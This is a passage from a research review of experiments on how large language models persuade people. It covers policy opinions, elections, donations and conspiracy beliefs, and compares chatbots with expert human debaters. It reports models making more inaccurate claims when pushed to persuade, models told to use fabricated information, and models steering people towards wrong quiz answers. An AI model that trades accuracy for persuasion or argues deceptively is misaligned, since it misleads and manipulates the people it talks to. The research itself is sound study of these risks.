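The information prompt had the largest total effect, at 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, and storytelling matched it.

These rankings apply to strategies as language models carry them out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may see a chatbot as less empathetic than a human, which would weaken strategies that depend on listening or shared experience. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share when a prompt tells it to do so. In the first set of conversations, which included many small models, the debate prompt gained more than the information prompt (1.97 points versus 1.41), although the information prompt produced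 more claims.

### How claims relate to opinions

The researchers had GPT-4o search 668,823 messages from the models for claims that could be checked against evidence. It found 466,769, about two for every three messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's.

Claim density is the number of such claims in one conversation. The researchers averaged claim density and final opinion for each prompt in each of four sets of conversations, which gave 32 pairs of averages. The average final opinion was 0.30 points higher for each additional claim (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, though its confidence interval was very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

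The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences in opinion between groups. But the researchers did not assign the number of claims, and each prompt changed several things at once, so the results don't establish that adding one fact to a conversation moves a person by 0.30 points. For example, a model told to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out a person's views first, spends its early turns on questions. It then makes fewer claims, but it also has less time to argue, and the person may wonder what the conversation is for. Any of these could explain why deep canvassing did badly.

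The table also contains exceptions. In the final experiment, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.91 points less persuasive. One possible reason is that many of its claims were about how many people support a policy, which is weak evidence of whether the policy is good.

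The gain per claim also varied. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, the information prompt added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points of opinion change relative to the basic prompt, or 0.41 points per extra claim. In the final experiment, it added 17.5 claims and 2.81 points, or 0.16 points per extra claim. Each further claim may add less once a conversation already contains many, but two comparisons are weak evidence for that.

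Claim density explains even less of the reward model's effect. The replies it selected contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better claims, timing or tone.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density accounts for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across their conditions, and 75 percent among the commercial models. They found a similar relationship when they replaced the count of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. Claim density therefore predicts well which conversations persuade, but the experiments don't show how much of this relationship is due to the claims themselves.

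A direct test of whether the number of claims drives opinion change would vary only that number and hold the arguments and tone constant. The 2026 experiments with expert human persuaders come closer to such a test by examining throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. Claim density has also failed to predict whether people act on what they are told, so at most it explains changes in opinion.

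### Persuasiveness and accuracy

If people respond to the number of claims, it matters whether the claims are true. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77, and 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The models were less accurate when they gave the most information. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. People who talked to the information-prompted version therefore read more claims that were true, but also nine or ten inaccurate ones instead of about two.

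Training sometimes involved a similar trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning on earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and barely changed persuasiveness.

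Among the open models with uniform training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater scale did not involve this trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. The trade-off arises when developers or prompts push a model of a given size to be more persuasive. One plausible reason is that a model has a limited number of strong, well-documented facts to draw on for any issue, so when it is pushed to make more claims, it uses weaker ones or invents some.

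Inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuades people. David Rand of MIT, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a change that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. But across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

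The accuracy scores are also somewhat uncertain. The automated ratings correlated with those of the two fact-checkers at 0.84, but every message in that check came from the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's scores also varied between two experiments conducted only weeks apart. With the information prompt, 56 percent of its claims were rated accurate in one experiment and 72 percent in the other, compared with 70 and 82 percent with other prompts. The information prompt lowered accuracy by at least 10 points in both experiments, so the comparison between prompts looks more dependable than any single score.

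### Combining the methods, and what remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much someone could change opinions by combining the best language model, prompt, training and personal data. They trained a statistical model to predict opinion change from these features, then used it to select the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects, using only predictions for conversations it had not been trained on. The actual effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The selected conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, almost twice the usual share.

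All of these figures describe opinions minutes after the conversation. In the first experiment, the researchers contacted people again after one month. The table covers those who answered both surveys.

| What people received | Effect at once | Effect after one month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 36 percent |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 8.99 points | 3.75 points | 42 percent |
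| 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 50 percent |

As the last row shows, the conversation's advantage of about three points over the written message had almost disappeared after a month. The researchers' test suggests that this decline is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The lasting effect was about the same for people who had argued with the model for nine minutes as for those who had read its case in one minute, although the one-month estimates are imprecise and some advantage may have survived.

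### Elections in three countries

Opinions about candidates should be harder to move than opinions about policies, because voters usually know the candidates already and many have picked a side. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Another experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. The experiments used three to five rounds of messages.

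People in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less. In the United States, models arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards him, and models arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her. The shifts were larger than studies of video advertisements typically find, though the comparison is indirect because the advertising figures come from separate experiments with different participants.

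Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts by telling the model not to use facts or evidence, which made it less persuasive. This complements the work on the information prompt, which adds facts to what a model would say anyway. However, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the test has a weakness, because forbidding a model to mention facts may make its replies worse in general. If someone asks what a candidate would do about rents and the model can't mention any policy or figure, the reply will probably seem evasive, and the person may lose patience.

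The models made inaccurate claims in this study too, and Lin and colleagues found more of them from models arguing for right-wing candidates. According to Nature Asia (2025), this happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the study, connect the problem to imbalances in the models' knowledge. On this view, instructing a model to be honest cannot fully correct errors it learned from its training data. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the study does not show how voters would respond to a chatbot that did not disclose that aim.

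### Newer models and the same prompt

Chen, Kalla and Le tested the information prompt most directly, using Hackenburg and colleagues' exact wording. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, included 19,145 Americans in total. The issues were raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and, from the group's earlier study, the college tuition policy for immigrants. The researchers measured whether people supported the chatbot's side after the conversation, and the effects are percentage-point differences from a placebo group.

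Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points across issues and prompts, compared with 15.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 for xAI's Grok 4. The uncertainty around these averages is large because effects differed between issues and between the two sides of each issue. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise. On that issue, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, a difference about three times its standard error.

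The information prompt did not help all of them:

| Model | Experiment | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |
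| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less so. The evidence is stronger for the drop in GPT. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and GPT-5 then lost twice as much. The gains for Claude and Grok are each smaller than their standard errors, so the data are also compatible with no benefit for any model. GPT-5 with the basic prompt had the highest estimate in the table.

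This finding counts against the idea that telling a model to use facts reliably makes it more persuasive. It counts less against the idea that claim density itself matters, because Chen and colleagues did not count claims. The newer models may already use plenty of facts with only the basic prompt, which would leave the information prompt little to add. The information prompt could also do harm by crowding out other kinds of appeal. Conversations with that prompt did contain fewer appeals to morals and values.

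Together, the three studies are consistent with the idea that a persuader needs some facts but gains little from adding more and more. Removing facts made the model in the election experiments less persuasive. Adding facts made most of the models from 2024 and early 2025 more persuasive, but made no difference on average for the models from late 2025. However, the benchmark covers only two issues and had American participants, while the British experiments covered 707 issues. These differences might explain some of the disagreement between the two.

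Chen and colleagues also analyzed the content of the conversations. One model compared sets of transcripts and proposed ten strategies that might explain why some were more persuasive. Another model then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. How heavily a conversation relied on named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's opinions changed. Each extra point on that rating was associated with a change of 0.007 on a five-point opinion scale (confidence interval −0.013 to 0.026).

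Calls to action, in which the model suggests a concrete step such as phoning a representative, had the strongest positive link to opinion change. Each extra point was associated with a shift of 0.379. Arguing against what the person had said had the strongest negative link, at −0.334. GPT-5 used calls to action unusually often with the basic prompt, and Chen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for its success.

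The direction of cause and effect is unclear. A model is more likely to suggest phoning a representative to someone who has begun to agree, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps objecting, so the ratings may partly reflect how well the persuasion was going. The finding on sources and numbers has the same problem. A model may cite more statistics when a person resists, which would hide a real benefit of citing them. The researchers present these results as associations.

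In the group's earlier experiments, chatbots did no better than political video ads. In the August 2025 benchmark, the four models raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate. The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, 13.6 points to 5.9, but that comparison deserves less weight. The minimum-wage video failed to load, so the researchers used an estimate from their previous study, adjusted for differences between the samples.

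### Facts that threaten people's loyalties

According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people judge evidence partly by whether it suits their group. A voter whose party opposes a carbon tax, for instance, would look harder for flaws in a study that supports the tax than in one that opposes it. On this view, facts have limited power in politics, and a persuader should appeal to people's values and identity instead, as in moral reframing.

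The chatbot experiments go against the strong version of this view. In the British experiments, models were most persuasive when they focused on facts, and moral reframing made them less persuasive. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot always argued against the opinion a person had just stated, and every model still persuaded people. The election results are the strongest evidence, because supporting Trump or Harris involves more loyalty than holding an opinion on tuition fees does. Rand told Scientific American that the findings contradict the common belief that people's political views are extremely hard to change.

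Hackenburg and colleagues relate their results to earlier research, including Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), which found that new information moved people in the same direction largely regardless of their prior beliefs. The small effect of personalisation is consistent with this finding. If people responded to arguments in very different ways, giving a model information about the person it was talking to should have increased its persuasiveness more.

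An average shift towards the chatbot's side rules out complete resistance, but it is consistent with a weaker form of motivated reasoning in which people discount unwelcome facts. If people gave unwelcome facts half the weight of welcome ones, for example, 20 unwelcome facts would still move them, but not as far as 20 welcome ones. To detect this discounting, researchers would have to present equally strong evidence for both sides and compare its effect on people whose loyalties it suited with its effect on people whose loyalties it threatened.

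Existing comparisons don't isolate how people's prior views or party loyalty affect persuasion. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved further than average, but they also had more room to move on a scale that ends at 100. In the American benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 26.2 points when arguing for the liberal position and 11.8 when arguing for the conservative one. Since the chatbot always opposed the person's own view, the two figures come from different groups of people, and the gap could reflect the people, the arguments or the two issues. On many of the British issues, party supporters may never have heard their party's position, so loyalty would give them little reason to resist a new fact.

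## Chatbots against expert human persuaders

Most of the effects reported so far come from comparing a chatbot with no persuasion, or with a leaflet or video, so they don't show whether a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person would. The most thorough test of this is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), later revised to include a follow-up survey and retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study compared chatbots with crowdworkers, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and tested whether higher throughput explains the chatbots' success.

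### How the contests worked

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The researchers recruited the persuadees through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Three experiments measured opinions and the fourth measured donations.

In the opinion experiments, persuadees rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a conversation. Every proposal mentioned a drawback, such as raising the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs would then work into their late 60s. Software matched each persuadee live with a human persuader, a model that argued for the proposal, or, as an active control, a model that chatted about a non-political topic. The median conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.

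The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or a model. They also did not ask persuadees to guess, because most people took part more than once and the question could have affected their later conversations.

The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All received the information prompt from the 2025 experiments.

### The human persuaders and how they did

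The researchers started with 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find better persuaders, they ran a separate three-week tournament in which 1,154 workers competed over four rounds, and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment.

The expert persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, choosing those they expected to argue most persuasively. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

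| Persuaders | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Effect relative to control | AI's lead (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top 10 percent | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes of £250 to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
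| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; same prizes | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone who matched the AI would have earned £15 each time.

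The AI's effect was about 12.9 points. The debaters achieved a little under two-thirds of that, and random laypeople a little over a third. Skill and preparation clearly helped people, but the experienced canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. The canvassers presumably gained most of their experience in spoken conversations, and little of it may carry over to typing to a stranger.

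Some individuals could have matched the AI even if the average persuader did not. The researchers therefore estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so a very high or low average is probably partly luck. To keep the estimates cautious, the researchers used a statistical model that pulls such averages towards the group average.

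Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5 percent level. Chance would produce about 16 if all of these persuaders were exactly as good as the AI. Each persuader had few conversations, so the analysis could have missed an exceptional individual, but the data show no evidence of one.

The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal, at 8.7 points for the 25th percentile of initial ratings and 3.7 for the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

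Between 3.5 and 5.0 percent of matched persuadees dropped out before the final measurement. In the first two experiments, dropout was lower among those who talked to an AI. The AI's lead stayed above zero when the researchers recalculated it under the most and least favourable assumptions about who was missing.

### Coaching the debaters

People improve at chess and Go by studying programs that beat them. To test whether people can improve at persuasion in the same way, the researchers invited the debaters back for a second experiment, and 43 came. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters used a coaching tool to practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how far they had persuaded the other person in each, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

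The debaters' messages became 19 percent longer, and they made 54 percent more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which chance could explain (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

After eight hours of coaching, the debaters trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points in their first experiment. (The table's figure of 4.6 points pools three experiments.) Coaching may have narrowed the gap somewhat, but the debaters were still well short of the AI.

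### Slowing down the AI

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, which averaged about 54 words. The AI started replying almost at once and wrote 294 words per reply. Over six turns, that comes to roughly 320 words from a debater and 1,760 from the AI. Someone talking to a debater would also have spent more than nine of the 14 minutes waiting.

The second experiment therefore included a constrained AI, which had to write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The delay was easy to impose, but models often ignored the instruction about length. The researchers corrected for this with a new target every day:

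target for the day = (debater average − share collected × AI's average so far) / (1 − share collected)

"Share collected" is the fraction of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose 40 percent are finished and the AI has averaged 60 words instead of 51. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the AI averages 45 words in the remaining conversations, the overall average will be 51.

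The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one. It was as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This was the only condition in which human persuaders matched the AI.

Because the researchers assigned the constraint at random, this is good evidence that throughput causes much of the AI's lead. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shorter replies, which contain less material, from that of the 92-second wait, which may bore or irritate the other person. Testing each limit alone would show which one matters.

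Persuadees' ratings of their partner suggest that constraining the AI made it less persuasive by weakening the material it presented. Ratings of argument strength and of how much persuadees had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale when the AI was constrained. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Persuadees rated the constrained AI as seeming 7.5 points more human, but it was still less persuasive than the faster version.

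### Whether claims explain the lead

The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, groups that made more claims were also more persuasive. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89).

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared people and AI after adjusting for the number of claims. When they left out the constrained AI, the remaining difference was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. On this analysis, an AI that made only as many claims as a person would be about as persuasive.

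The R² of 0.89 describes group averages, and individual responses vary far more. R² is also 0.89 among the human groups alone, but there are only four of them. With four data points, two unrelated quantities would show a relationship at least that strong about 6 percent of the time.

In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the unconstrained AI's 25 extra claims should have added roughly 7.5 points over the constrained AI, but the observed difference was 4.2. The most likely reason is diminishing returns, and the 2025 results also showed some signs of this.

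The results fit better with a rule in which each doubling of claims adds the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 is 1.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 2.6 points. The thirteenth claim would add 0.30 points and the thirty-seventh only 0.10. This agrees with the earlier slope, which comes mostly from conversations with fewer than 22 claims. However, two conditions can't establish the shape of a curve, and the studies differed in participants, issues and models.

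The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain by the number of claims alone. The debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation after coaching, a 54 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The constrained AI made 12, in slightly shorter messages. At 0.30 points each, its about seven extra claims should have put it 2.2 points ahead, which is outside the confidence interval.

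When the researchers included the constrained AI in their adjusted comparison, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, though this could be chance (−0.1 to 3.0). Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or connected better with the other person. Or a model that has to fit many facts into 51 words may leave out the explanation that makes them convincing. In either case, the experiment provides stronger evidence for throughput as the cause than for the number of claims.

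### Earlier contests and a different explanation

Earlier comparisons between models and people had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* attributes much of the variation to context, such as the subject of the conversation.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading. In the experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions involved trivia, illusions or forecasting. Most quiz takers had a chat partner, either Claude or a person, who tried to steer them to the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

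Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human partners. The gap was bigger when the partner was pushing a wrong answer:

| | With Claude | With a person | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the partner to a correct answer | 88.6 percent | 85.1 percent | – |
| Followed the partner to a wrong answer | 45.7 percent | 35.4 percent | – |
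| Quiz score when the partner argued for correct answers | 82.4 percent | 78.0 percent | 70.2 percent |
| Quiz score when the partner argued for wrong answers | 55.1 percent | 62.4 percent | 70.2 percent |

Participants' wish to please the researcher is less likely to affect quiz scores than opinion ratings, because quiz takers lost money by following bad advice. But the two also measure different things, since a person with no idea who won a football match decades ago has only their partner's advice to go on, whereas most people already have some view of the monarchy.

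Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about four by the tenth. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude on 60.5 percent of questions, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. The same experience with a human partner made no significant difference. People may have become suspicious of Claude's polished style after seeing it used for a false answer. Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation on each issue, so they give people little chance to learn this way.

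A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. DeepSeek's overall lead (62.6 percent to 59.3) could have been due to chance, but the model was significantly better than the humans at arguing for wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude succeeded partly because it expressed more conviction. They counted "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and found that Claude used more of them and that heavier use was associated with more persuasion. When they analysed several features of the text together, only maximizers accounted for a statistically significant part of Claude's lead.

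Their estimates don't rule out the possibility that the AI was more persuasive because it wrote more, though. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14, nearly the same ratio as between the AI and the elite debaters. In the combined analysis, word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points of the lead and maximizers for 1.4, but the word-count estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. DeepSeek also used maximizers more often than Claude and persuaded less. The researchers are cautious about the maximizer explanation because a count of confident words may stand in for other features of a model's writing.

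Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested fixed persuasive messages written by GPT-4 and by eight American political consultants. The consultants' messages were under 200 words and GPT-4's had the same average length, so the model couldn't gain an advantage by producing more text. The researchers showed 4,955 people these messages, which were about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether elections are rigged.

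GPT-4 was on average 2 to 3 points more persuasive than the eight consultants. The whole advantage came from right-leaning messages, where it led by 3.4 to 6.3 points. On left-leaning messages, the differences were small and could be chance. The left-leaning messages are probably the fairest comparison, because the consultants were all Democrats and may have been worse at arguing for positions they rejected. There were also only three human messages for each side of each issue, so one weak message could noticeably lower the average.

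Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, also found that a model and human experts performed about equally. They had Llama 3.1 405B compete in 100 formal debates of six turns each against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing which debater was the model. Llama won 51.2 percent of the judgments and ranked sixth of 21 on average score. It scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models might do better. Debaters also have the chance to answer every claim their opponent makes, which people often can't do when a chatbot tries to persuade them in an ordinary chat.

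### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's lead in changing opinions extended to changing actions. They worked with the fundraising firm AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They chose that charity so that the 18 canvassers could argue for a cause they knew. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, the person being persuaded received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

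According to the revised paper, people gave 14.7 pence more of their pound after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser. The June version reported a difference of 10.8 pence (confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). In that version, Claude raised donations by 17.2 pence and canvassers by 6.4 pence relative to a neutral chat, which led to the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect was 0.0 to 12.8 pence.

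In the June analysis, the share of people who gave something was also 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more.

Persuadees then rated their partner on 14 items covering seven ways of encouraging a donation, such as stirring emotion or helping the person form a plan to give. Claude scored higher on all 14, including those on methods it had not been instructed to use. The researchers took this as a sign that the AI was better in many ways. But people who enjoyed a conversation often rate everything about it favourably, so the scores are weak evidence of which method worked.

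The stakes were low. The persuadees were giving away a pound they had only just received, which is easier than giving money they had earned or planned to spend. AppcoUK's donors had given about £36 each on average, and it is not known whether Claude could persuade people to give that much from their own bank accounts.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all persuadees to a follow-up survey. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and about five months for the other two. People who had discussed a policy rated it again, and those from the donation experiment received another £1 and were offered the same choice again.

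Only 1.9 points of the AI's 12.9-point effect on opinions remained, or about 15 percent. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month, so the effect seems to lose much of its size early and keep shrinking afterwards. The human persuaders' effects also shrank substantially. If they shrank in the same proportion, the AI's lead over the debaters would have dropped from 4.6 points to about 0.7, which is too small for this survey to detect reliably.

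There was no detectable lasting effect on donations. This matters more to charities looking for regular donors than to those that want a single, immediate gift.

### Conditions that favoured the AI

The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. Human persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for an answer, so they had to compose every message on the spot, even the debaters who had spent hours on research. These restrictions are a serious objection to the comparison, because only a limit on throughput closed the gap between chatbots and humans. A campaign worker with a file of good answers might send 200 words in ten seconds and do considerably better than the debaters did, although prepared answers would fit the individual less well. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down.

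The restriction to text matters for the same reason. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150. A talking AI would have to slow down to about the speed of human speech to be understood. The comparisons with video suggest that the same words can persuade about equally well whether written or spoken. But if throughput explains most of the AI's lead, the lead should be much smaller in spoken conversation, though no one has yet run this contest aloud.

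All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A doctor, colleague or sister has a history with the person and some standing to give advice. The researchers note that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already trust. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the lead probably doesn't hold outside the lab. Linch counts building relationships and winning attention as parts of persuasion, and these experiments tested neither.

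Paying participants probably helped the AI more than it helped the human persuaders, because the benefit of writing more depends on a patient reader. At a normal reading speed, six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes. Someone paid around £12 an hour will usually read them, but an unpaid reader might skim the first reply and close the app. A debater's 54 words are more likely to be read in full.

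Finally, persuadees didn't know whom they were talking to. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found in its debate experiments that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. If that applied here, telling persuadees about the AI would have reduced its lead. But some probably suspected it anyway, because the AI could write 294 words in under a second, much faster than a person.

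## Persuading people out of conspiracy theories and into them

The debaters and chatbots in those contests argued over policies that sensible people disagree about, so we can't tell from the results whether dialogue favours the side that is right. Conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people, are a better test, because most of the ones people name in experiments are false. If a chatbot can talk people out of such theories more easily than into them, being right gives a persuader some advantage.

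### Talking believers out of a theory

The first large test was *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address each person's own reasons for believing. Two people who think the Moon landing was faked may have quite different reasons, and a general rebuttal may address neither person's. By contrast, a common view in psychology is that people hold conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as the need for certainty or control, so evidence should do little to change their minds.

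Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a one-sentence statement, which they rated from 0 to 100. The software then used the person's explanation as the opening message of the chat and gave the model their rating, so the model's first reply could address that person's reasons. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed a neutral topic.

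In one experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group (confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in a second it fell by 12.3 points more. Both drops are about 20 percent of people's initial belief. In the first experiment, 27.4 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. Belief fell by 5.8 points even among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview.

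The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from the ratings given right after the chat. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, well over half of the effect on political opinions disappeared within a month. One untested explanation is that a person who has learned why a piece of evidence fails may not go back to relying on it, whereas someone with a new opinion on pensions keeps hearing the other side.

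*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the article, which it had published. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a code-merging error left stray rows in the public data, and that the analysis did not apply the screening rules consistently with the article. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited a corrected dataset, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. After the correction, belief still dropped by about 20 percent and the drop still persisted after two months, but the more exact figures above come from the original version. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

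### Facts, tone and the belief that the partner is a machine

The model in these experiments was polite, wrote at length, answered individual points and looked like a neutral machine. Any of these features might have caused the change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied them one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
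|---|---|
| Standard: the model argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| The model has instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The model writes about half as many words | 13.8 points |
| Participants are told that the exchange is a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants are told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| The model has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

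Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. Each of the other comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. Telling people about the AI's aim reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the interval includes a reduction of up to 6.1, so the result is compatible with the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when people read the chatbot's instructions.

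Removing the facts also changed other parts of the replies. The model used far more stories and metaphors, and appealed more to the harm that conspiracy theories do. As in the election experiments, it may also have written worse replies. The version with half as many words is a useful test of whether the number of claims matters, though. It contained 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2 and was no less effective.

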